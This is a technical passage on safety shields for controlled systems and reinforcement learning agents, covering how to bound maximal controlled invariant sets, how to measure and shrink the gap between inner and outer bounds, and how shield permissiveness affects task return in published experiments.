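The gap between the bounds is 0.375. Of this, 0.333 consists of states that a better shield could allow. The other 0.042 consists of doomed states that the outer bound fails to exclude. With a longer time horizon, the outer bound excludes more of them.

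| Time horizon | Outer area | Gap | Recoverable share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.000 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 3.807 | 0.474 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 3.708 | 0.375 | 89% |
| 0.75 | 3.672 | 0.339 | 98% |
| 1 | 3.667 | 0.333 | 100% |

A horizon of 1 gives the exact MCI set, because full braking stops the trolley from any permitted speed within 1 time unit. The recoverable share also depends on the shield. If the designer assumes 80 per cent of the real braking strength, the inner area rises to 3.583 and the gap at horizon 0.5 falls to 0.125, of which only two thirds is recoverable. If the designer assumes full strength, the shield is perfect, and the remaining gap of 0.042 comes entirely from the outer bound. As a shield improves, the engineer has to tighten the outer bound as well, or the gap will overstate how much more a shield could permit.

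The half-strength shield also shows how much the measures can differ. Compared with the MCI set, its volume ratio is 0.91 but its scaling factor is only 0.78. The scaling factor is lower because the corner state (0.5, 1) is only just safe, while the shield allows top speed only up to position 0. The Hausdorff distance is 0.24 with position in metres and speed in metres per second, but 0.49 with speed in decimetres per second, because that stretches the speed axis tenfold. The volume ratio and the scaling factor do not change with the units.

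### Settling an undecided state

An engineer can often find out whether a state in the gap is safe. If some admissible control steers it into the inner bound without leaving X, it is safe, and the engineer can add it and every state along the way to the inner bound. If the engineer proves that every admissible control eventually takes it out of X, it is unsafe and can be removed from the outer bound.

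The state (0.9, 0.4) lies outside the half-strength inner bound, which at this speed ends at position 0.84. Under full braking, the trolley reaches (0.96, 0.2) after 0.2 time units. At that speed the inner bound ends at exactly 0.96, so the trolley has entered it and (0.9, 0.4) is safe.

The state (0.55, 1) is doomed, because full braking would stop the trolley only at 1.05. The outer bound with horizon 0.5 still contains this state, because the trolley takes 0.68 time units to reach the wall. A horizon of 0.7 rules it out. The linear certificates for this system would not rule it out even when combined, because at top speed they exclude only positions beyond 0.75.

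One successful trajectory proves a state safe, but proving a state doomed requires ruling out every control. In example B, simulating full braking is enough to prove a state doomed, because full braking keeps the trolley further left at each moment than any other input would. For most systems, the engineer needs a more general argument.

For a discrete-time linear system with polytopic limits and no disturbance, two linear programs can test whether a given state is safe or doomed, provided the inner bound is also a polytope. The first searches for N inputs that keep the state in X and end in the inner bound. If it has a solution, the state is safe. The second drops the requirement to end in the inner bound. If it has no solution, no controller can keep the system in X for N steps, so the state is doomed. If only the second has a solution, the test is inconclusive, and the engineer can try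 a larger N.

In example A with the four-step bounds, the state 0.97 moves to 0.94 and then 0.88 under full correction, so N = 2 proves it safe. The state 1.03 leaves X at the sixth step, so N = 6 proves it doomed. The state 1 is safe only because full correction can hold it still, so it never enters the inner bound and no N proves it safe.

With disturbances, a fixed list of inputs is not enough, and the engineer needs a feedback rule that reaches the inner bound under every possible disturbance. For nonlinear systems, a failed search for a safe trajectory does not prove that none exists, because the optimiser may have missed one. Proving that none exists requires a method that covers all inputs, such as a sum-of-squares certificate or bounds on whole boxes of states.

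An engineer can decide with little effort whether more work on a shield is worthwhile by taking a random sample of gap states and settling whether each is safe. In example B with horizon 0.5, about 89 of 100 sampled states would be safe, and the engineer would estimate the recoverable area as 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.012. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of state variables, though settling each one may take longer in a larger system. The engineer has to count any states that remain unsettled as possible gains.

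Some shields check whether a state is safe while the machine is running, by planning a backup manoeuvre into a known safe set. Schoellig and colleagues point out that these predictive safety filters do not need a large precomputed safe set. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that finds backups by sampling sequences of inputs. For many robots, a sequence that slows the machine down is enough. These shields do only the first half of the procedure, and they block the agent's action if they don't find a backup in time, even if one exists.

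### When a convex outer bound cannot close the gap

Many methods represent sets as polytopes or ellipsoids, which are convex. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If the MCI set is not convex, every convex outer bound also includes the doomed states that lie between safe ones.

Suppose a post on the trolley's track blocks the positions between −0.1 and 0.1. The trolley can no longer pass from one side to the other, and on each side it must be able to stop before both the post and the wall. The constraint set now has area 3.6. Removing its four doomed corners, each of area 1/6, leaves an MCI set of area 2.933.

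The states (−0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.8) are both safe, since the trolley needs only 0.32 units to stop. The state (−0.2, 0.8) lies on the line between them, so every convex outer bound contains it, but it is doomed because the post is only 0.1 away. The engineer can discard the blocked positions, which already violate the constraints, but the two doomed corners next to the post remain, with a combined area of 0.333. No convex outer bound can exclude any state in these corners, however long the engineer runs the computation, so about 10 per cent of the outer bound will always look recoverable.

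Computing a separate outer bound for each side of the post solves the problem here. More generally, the engineer can use sets of boxes or unions of convex sets, as Rungger and Tabuada do for regions with obstacles. Outer bounds from occupation measures can also be non-convex, because each is the set where a polynomial v is nonnegative, and that set can be non-convex even though the program that computes v is convex.

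A convex inner bound has the opposite problem, because with the post in place it can cover only one side of the track, which is half of the MCI set. The union of two inner bounds, one for each side, recovers the other half.

### How published shields compare

Few papers compare a shield with the maximal set, because the shield is usually meant to avoid computing that set. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) makes the comparison for a linear system small enough to allow it. Its shield plans ten steps ahead and looks for a backup trajectory that works for every disturbance. Earlier predictive filters corrected for disturbances with feedback chosen in advance. This shield optimises the feedback together with the trajectory at every step, so it can find safe backups from more states.

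The test system was a discrete-time double integrator with position and speed between −5 and 5, inputs between −3 and 3, and disturbances of up to 0.3 in each state variable. Leeman and colleagues plotted the safe sets alongside the robust MCI set. They describe their own safe set as nearly maximal and significantly larger than an earlier filter's, but give no percentages.

They also measured lost permissiveness by comparing the largest change each shield might make to a proposed input, which is easy to compute in example A. At x = 0.4, the worst proposal is u = 1. A shield built on the MCI set reduces it to 0.2, a change of 0.8, while one built on the four-step inner bound changes it by 0.8625. In the double integrator, the new shield made smaller changes than the earlier one but took longer to compute them.

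| Shield | Average time per decision |
|---|---|
| Earlier predictive filter | 4.8 ms |
| Filter that also optimises the feedback | 65.7 ms |
| Fixed square, computed in advance | 0.031 ms |

The last row shows a simplified version that allows an input if the next state is certain to lie in a square computed beforehand. Under the stored backup controller, the state may leave the square, but it always returns within ten steps and the limits hold in the meantime. The square includes some states that the earlier filter does not cover, but leaves out some that a simple linear controller could keep safe.

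For larger systems, the maximal safe set is often unavailable as a benchmark. Wabersich and colleagues tested their method on a chain of five masses connected by springs and dampers, with ten states and five inputs. In 1 second, they computed an inner bound in the form of a zonotope, a symmetric polytope made by adding line segments, with 50 segments. They stopped computing the maximal set after 24 hours, so the share of it that the zonotope covers is unknown. Even if that computation had finished, the comparison would have been between sets for two different problems, because the zonotope allowed for an artificial disturbance and the maximal set did not.

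The simulation used the zonotope scaled by 0.9 as the safe set and kept the rest as a region from which the shield could bring the system back. This scaling shortens the zonotope by 10 per cent in every direction, which in ten dimensions leaves only 35 per cent of its volume.

Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2026), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, compute an ellipsoid that keeps a small quadrotor from tilting too far. The state has six variables, three for orientation and three for rotation speed. They call the ellipsoid maximal, meaning the largest their program can certify. They compare their method with an older one that treats the nonlinear part of the dynamics as a disturbance. Across 120 combinations of angle and speed limits, the new method always found an ellipsoid, while the older one found one in 35. Where both worked, the new ellipsoid's volume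 was a median of 1.49 times the older one's, and at most 11.4 times. In six dimensions, these ratios correspond to average increases in width of 7 and 50 per cent.

These figures show an improvement over another inner bound, but not how much remains to be gained. Pordal and colleagues also report the ellipsoid's share of a box around the constraint set, which is hard to interpret on its own. The constraints limit the length of each of two groups of three variables, so the constraint set fills only 27 per cent of the box, and no ellipsoid that respects both limits can fill more than 8.1 per cent. A share of 5 per cent would therefore be quite good for an ellipsoid, even though it looks low.

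The volume of the ellipsoid also overstates how much freedom the agent has. The shield blends the agent's input with that of a backup controller in proportions that depend on V, which rises from 0 at the centre of the ellipsoid to 1 at its edge. The agent has full control only where V is at most 0.1, which in six dimensions is 0.1 per cent of the ellipsoid's volume. The backup controller has full control where V is at least 0.9, which is 27 per cent of the volume. The agent may still spend most of its time near the centre. In the gentlest of three simulated flights, the shield hardly changed the quadrotor's path.

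### Enlarging the safe set during operation

A shield that determines whether a gap state is safe can store the result and reuse it. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) develops this idea for shields that simulate a fixed backup controller over a given time horizon. A longer horizon makes such a shield more permissive, but each decision takes more computation.

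In Example B, with full braking as the backup and a look-ahead of 0.5 time units, the shield accepted only speeds up to 0.5, and the accepted states covered an area of 1.96. If the shield stores all of those states and uses them as a new target, the system can reach them from every safe state by braking for another 0.5 time units. The shield then accepts the whole MCI set, which has area 11/3, with the same look-ahead.

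The shield can't store a continuous region point by point, so Uzun and Daş use balls placed along backup trajectories. The backup controller must carry every state in one ball into the next, and the last ball must lie in the original safe set or in a ball stored earlier. Further conditions prevent the state from leaving the safe region between balls. Uzun and Daş prove that the union of the balls and the original set is then invariant, and that the machine stays safe when the shield adds more balls during operation. They also prove that such a chain exists along any finite backup trajectory that stays strictly inside the constraints and ends in the interior of a known safe set.

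In one simulated test of the shield, a quadrotor had to descend into a narrow slot. The backup controller flew it back up to hover at a height of 12, and the horizon was 5 seconds. At first, the lowest height at which the shield accepted the quadrotor at rest was 8.64. Three additions lowered this limit to 5.33, then 2.36 and finally −0.49, which was low enough to reach the goal at height 0. Without storage, the quadrotor stopped at 8.64 with the same horizon and at 5.04 with a horizon of 7.5 seconds. It needed a horizon of 10 seconds to reach the goal.

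The final shield stored 6,229 balls, which increased the computing time per step from 0.6 to 1.1 milliseconds, not counting the simulation of the backup controller. Doubling the horizon instead would have increased the simulation time from 1.2 to 2.5 milliseconds.

Uzun and Daş did not compute an outer bound, but the true limit is easy to find for a quadrotor at rest. Its motors are strong enough to hover, so it can stay safe at any height above the slot's floor at −2. The undecided stretch above the floor therefore shrank from 10.64 to 1.51, and nearly all of what remained was recoverable. The limit is harder to find for a moving quadrotor, and the stored set can never include states from which only a different backup manoeuvre would succeed.

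## What the gap means for task performance

A more permissive shield gives the agent more freedom, but the machine's owner usually wants something more specific, such as faster deliveries. Enlarging the safe set can't lower the best achievable performance, though how much it helps depends on the task, and sometimes it doesn't help at all. This is a weaker claim than the common view, expressed in *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023), that larger safe sets significantly boost performance and that designers should therefore make them as large as possible.

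In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward at every step. Its return is the sum of these rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

### Learning behind the least restrictive shield

By comparing two decision processes, Oh and colleagues prove that the least restrictive shield does not reduce the agent's return in the long run. Many researchers have assumed that a shield must reduce return because it takes choices away from the agent.

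The first is a safety-critical MDP, an ordinary MDP with a set of failure states. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that avoid failure forever with probability 1. The second is a filtered MDP. Its states are those of the MCI set, and every action the agent proposes passes through the least restrictive shield before it takes effect. The agent can propose any action, doesn't need to know the shield exists, and receives the reward for the action actually carried out.

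The theorem has three parts. Training in the filtered MDP never leads to a failure. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one. If a policy's return is within ε of the best in the filtered MDP, then using that policy with the same shield gives a return within ε of the best safe return in the original problem.

Example A shows why the third part holds. At x = 0.5, the least restrictive shield permits inputs from −1 to 0. The agent can propose anything from −1 to 1, but the machine always receives an input between −1 and 0. The agent can obtain any input in that range because the shield does not change permitted proposals, so choosing from the full range is as good as choosing from the permitted range. The same is true in every state, so both processes have the same Bellman equation, which determines the best return from each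 state. With discounting, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns are also the same.

The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in the MCI set and that the dynamics, rewards and shield don't change over time. Convergence also requires the algorithm's usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, to hold while the shield is active. The most demanding assumption is that the shield uses the exact MCI set.

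Oh and colleagues had no such set for their experiments, which used a simulated car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. The researchers tested the two approximate shields described earlier, one based on a learned judgement of each state and the other on simulated runs to a standstill. They compared these with two methods that ran without a shield, soft actor-critic (SAC) and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). SAC was also the learning algorithm behind the shields, while CPO limits the expected cost of violations.

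| | Goal | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Violations with the simulation-based shield, five runs | 0 | 0 |
| Return with the simulation-based shield | about the same as SAC | clearly higher than SAC |
| Return of CPO within the same budget | much lower | close to nothing |

With much longer training, CPO caught up in the Goal task but stayed below the simulation-based shield in the Circle task. These results show that a shield need not reduce return in practice. They don't test the theorem's equality, because nobody knows the best safe return in either task. When a shielded agent beats an unshielded one, we can conclude only that the unshielded one had not learned the best policy.

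### The loss from a smaller set

The proof works just as well for a smaller controlled invariant set S, if the shield permits exactly the actions that keep the next state in S. The agent then approaches the best return among policies that stay in S. Write V_S(x) for that return from the starting state x, and V_MCI(x) for the best return of any safe policy. The cost of using the smaller set is

loss(x) = V_MCI(x) − V_S(x).

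The loss is never negative, because every policy that stays in S also stays in the MCI set. It is zero if some optimal safe policy never leaves S. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) proves the corresponding result for shields that simulate a backup controller. The best return such a shield allows is at most the best safe return, and the two are equal if the shield allows an optimal safe policy.

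An engineer who knows only the two bounds can compute V_S from the inner one but needs an upper limit on V_MCI. One such limit is the highest reward available anywhere in the outer bound, which takes less computation than finding V_MCI exactly. In principle, the outer bound also determines the exact value, because a trajectory that stays in it forever also stays in X forever and so never leaves the MCI set, but finding the best such trajectory is as hard as the original problem.

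Suppose the reward in example A is x and performance is the long-run average reward. After four steps of each iteration, the inner bound ends at 0.9375 and the outer bound at 1.0625. The best policy the shield permits moves the state to 0.9375 and holds it there, so its average reward is 0.9375. No safe policy can average more than 1.0625, because its state would have to leave the outer bound. A better shield can therefore add at most 0.125. The true gain is 0.0625, because the least restrictive shield lets the agent hold the state at 1.

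### Bounding the best safe return directly

The engineer can also bound the return without computing an outer set. In example A, rearranging x⁺ = 2x + u gives

x = (x⁺ − x) − u.

When we average both sides over T steps, the terms in brackets cancel except for those at the first and last states. Both of these lie between −2 and 2, so they contribute at most 4/T. The average of −u is at most 1, so no safe policy can have a long-run average above 1. A better shield can therefore add at most 0.0625, which equals the true gain.

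In general, this method looks for a function h and a number c such that

reward ≤ c + h(x) − h(f(x, u)) for all x in X and u in U.

The long-run average of any safe policy is then at most c, provided h is bounded on X. Example A uses h = −x and c = 1.

Occupation measures give the same kind of bound for discounted returns. The return is ∫ r dμ, which is linear in the occupation measure μ, where r is the reward. The engineer can fix the starting state, keep the linear equation that every occupation measure satisfies, and maximise ∫ r dμ instead of the volume of starting states. *On Infinite Linear Programming and the Moment Approach* (2017) writes discounted control problems as linear programs of this kind, including problems with limits on the state. Every safe policy has an occupation measure that meets the program's conditions, so the optimal value is at least the best safe return. As in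 the volume program, the bound stays valid with only finitely many moments.

The dual program looks for a polynomial again. Korda, Henrion and Jones (2016), in *Convergence rates of moment-sum-of-squares hierarchies for optimal control problems*, state it in continuous time for a cost l(x, u), which one can think of as a negative reward:

maximise the average of V over X, subject to l − βV + grad V · f ≥ 0 on X × U.

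Any V that meets the condition, whatever its degree, is a lower bound on the cost of every safe policy. The average error provably shrinks at least as fast as 1/log log d, where d is the degree of V. But the proof assumes that the optimal cost is smooth on all of X. This assumption fails whenever the MCI set is smaller than X, because no policy can meet the constraints from a state outside the MCI set, so the cost there is infinite.

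An earlier paper, *Controller design and value function approximation for nonlinear dynamical systems* (Korda, Henrion and Jones, 2015), avoids infinite costs by letting the controller stop at any moment and incur a one-off cost M. M is set above the discounted cost of running forever at the highest possible cost rate, so a controller that can keep the system safe never gains by stopping. The optimal cost on the MCI set is therefore unchanged, and states outside the set have a finite cost of at most M. The method does not require computing the MCI set first.

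Their method extracts a controller from one sum-of-squares program, bounds that controller's cost from above with a second, and bounds the optimal cost from below with a third. They tested it on a slightly nonlinear double integrator that had to stay in the unit disc, with the squared distance from the centre as its cost. The controller had degree 6 and the two bounds had degree 14. On average over the disc, the upper bound exceeded the lower one by 19.5 per cent. Part of that difference may be due to the controller and part to the looseness of the bounds. The average also includes doomed states. They left open whether the lower bound converges to the optimal cost as the degree grows.

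An engineer can compare a bound like this with the measured return of a trained, shielded agent. If the two differ by 2 per cent, a better shield or more training can add at most that much. If they differ by 40 per cent, the shield may be too restrictive, the agent may need more training, or the bound may be loose. Solving the program again with the inner bound in place of X helps to distinguish these causes, because it gives an upper bound on the agent's return under the present shield. If the agent's return is close to this second bound, more training won't help much.

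### When volume misleads

In one example, a robot that can stop instantly moves between two square rooms, each of area 1, joined by a corridor 0.2 long and 0.1 wide. The robot starts in the left room and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a charger in the right one. All the free space is safe, so the MCI set has area 2.02.

An inner bound made up of the two rooms without the corridor covers 99 per cent of this area. It is controlled invariant, since the robot can always stand still. But a shield built on this bound never lets the robot leave the left room, so the robot loses the entire reward because of a 1 per cent gap.

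The inner bound can easily miss a narrow passage, for instance when a grid cell is wider than the corridor, so the engineer should check whether it connects the start to the goal. Checking the outer bound is also useful, because if it doesn't connect them, no safe controller can get from the start to the goal.

Large gaps can also be harmless. In example B, several shields of very different sizes are possible for the trolley. One assumes brakes of half the real strength, and another looks only 0.5 time units ahead, so it limits the speed to 0.5. We can compare the shields on two tasks. In the first, the reward is the trolley's position, so the best policy is to park at the right wall (position 1). In the second, the trolley must travel from rest at the left wall to rest at the right wall as quickly as possible.

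| Shield | Share of MCI area | Best long-run average position | Shortest crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 100% | 1 | 3.0 |
| Half-strength brakes | 91% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Look-ahead of 0.5 | 53% | 1 | 4.5 |

The shield with the short look-ahead rejects nearly half of the MCI set, but this does not reduce performance in the parking task because the trolley can still rest at the wall. In the crossing task, the shield rejects the fast states, so the trip takes 50 per cent longer.

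The crossing times come from the highest speed each set allows at each position. With the half-strength shield, the trolley accelerates for 1 time unit, travels at full speed for 0.5 and then needs 2 to slow down along the edge of the set, for a total of 3.5. The same calculation on an outer bound, the set of states from which the trolley can stay in X for 0.5 time units, gives 2.97, and no shield can allow a faster crossing. The designer of the half-strength shield therefore knows, without the exact MCI set, that a better shield can save at most 0.53 time units, compared with a true saving of 0.5.

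### Experiments with smaller and larger safe sets

Yun and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence because they used the same method to train agents with a smaller and a larger safe set. The smaller set came from a hand-designed backup controller, and the larger one from a backup controller trained to reach a small certified set quickly. As with Oh and colleagues' simulation-based shield, the learned part needs no proof.

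One task was to steer a wheeled vehicle along a wavy path while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre line. The other was to fly a quadrotor with ten state variables through a vertical loop under a ceiling that cut off the top of the loop. Ten agents were trained for each combination, and each agent was tested on 1,000 episodes. None of the agents broke a constraint.

| | Smaller set | Larger set |
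|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: measured size of the set | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Vehicle: sideways error | 0.97 m | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle: speed error | 0.43 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| Quadrotor: task-relevant states with a safe backup | 60% | 84% |
| Quadrotor: position error | 1.34 m | 0.59 m |
| Quadrotor: velocity error | 1.69 m/s | 0.78 m/s |

The larger set roughly halved the position errors, but the vehicle's speed error nearly doubled. Yun and colleagues attribute this increase to a reward that weights sideways position more heavily than speed. For the quadrotor, the share of near-ceiling states with a safe backup rose from 35.5 to 69.3 per cent. The set therefore grew most where the task required it, and a similar increase elsewhere might have helped much less.

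The constraint set alone gives a rough limit on how much the vehicle could still improve. The path swings 2.5 metres to either side, but the vehicle may go only 1.8 metres. If the path consists of whole cycles, even the best safe controller, which would follow the path perfectly up to the limit and wait there until the path came back, would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.35 metres. The remaining error is 0.53 metres, so a better shield and better training could together remove at most about 0.18 metres.

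In a separate test with a longer backup time, the learned set covered 98.2 per cent of a numerical approximation of the MCI set at 5 metres per second. Yun and colleagues did not report the tracking error for that set, so the test doesn't show how much tracking would improve if the set covered the rest.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) varied permissiveness more finely, but with shields that accept some risk. The shield normally allows an action if the estimated chance of failure within a given number of steps is at most 5 per cent. A longer look-ahead usually makes the shield stricter. The table gives the average reward over 100 repetitions, with the share of unsafe episodes in brackets.

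| Look-ahead (steps) | Gravity | Aircraft | Sinkholes | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 (47.1%) | 14.50 (8.2%) | 48.50 (3.3%) | 9.57 (40.1%) |
| 50 | 19.36 (13.2%) | 14.89 (8.3%) | 57.12 (3.4%) | 9.57 (40.1%) |
| 100 | 8.27 (4.0%) | 14.89 (8.3%) | 57.05 (3.7%) | 5.12 (0.0%) |
| 200 | 1.24 (1.5%) | 14.89 (8.3%) | 57.18 (3.6%) | 5.12 (0.0%) |

In the gravity task, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints around a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are riskier. Nearly all the reward disappears as the shield gets stricter. In the aircraft task, where the agent must avoid another plane, the look-ahead makes almost no difference. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a dangerous, higher-reward one, so the results change abruptly when the shield starts to block the dangerous road.

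Most of the reward lost in the gravity task results from lowering the risk rather than from needless restriction. A fairer comparison holds the risk roughly constant. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, the agent earned 19.86 under a shield that used the true transition probabilities, and 4.5 per cent of episodes were unsafe. Under a shield that estimated those probabilities, it earned 8.27, with about 4 per cent unsafe. At nearly the same risk, the agent lost more than half of its reward because the shield's model was less accurate.

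More data can recover such losses. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built shields using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. With more samples, the return rose towards that of a shield with a perfect model, and the required level of safety held throughout. In one version of a Pacman game, too few samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the safety requirement.

### When a stricter shield speeds up learning

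Comparisons of optimal returns describe an agent that has finished learning. When training is limited, a smaller set of choices can help, because the agent wastes less time on bad ones. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) studies agents that may choose only from relevant actions in each state, and reports that such restrictions usually speed up convergence.

Oh and colleagues saw this in the Circle task, where agents learned much faster with the simulation-based shield than with the other methods. They attribute this to the task's reward for high speed close to a wall. An unshielded agent that tries to go faster keeps hitting the wall, which ends the episode, while the shielded one keeps collecting useful experience. The effect was weaker in the Goal task, where the shortest route often avoids the obstacles.

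Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross a slippery grid with lava, using shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The stricter shield kept the agent further from the lava. With either shield, agents earned high reward early in training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava. In a second task with a pursuing adversary, the agent learned to escape only with a shield, and the unshielded agent's reward stayed low.

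The sinkholes column in the table shows a similar benefit. Increasing the look-ahead from 6 to 50 steps raised the reward from 48.50 to 57.12, while the share of unsafe episodes stayed almost the same.

Strict shields can also slow learning. Brorholt and colleagues' shield treats an action as dangerous and blocks it when there is little data about it, so the agent never collects the data that would show the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in its random exploratory moves, which make up 5 per cent of its steps. This helps the shield improve but makes training somewhat less safe. If the designer has a valid inner bound, the agent can explore freely inside it without that loss of safety, although it learns nothing first-hand about the states outside.

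Performance also depends on whether the agent trains with the shield in place. Yun and colleagues tested quadrotor agents that had trained without the shield and received it afterwards. These agents remained safe in every episode, but their tracking was 41 to 45 per cent worse than that of agents trained with the shield. An engineer who adds a shield to a trained agent and sees performance drop may therefore blame the size of the safe set for a loss that retraining with the shield could recover.
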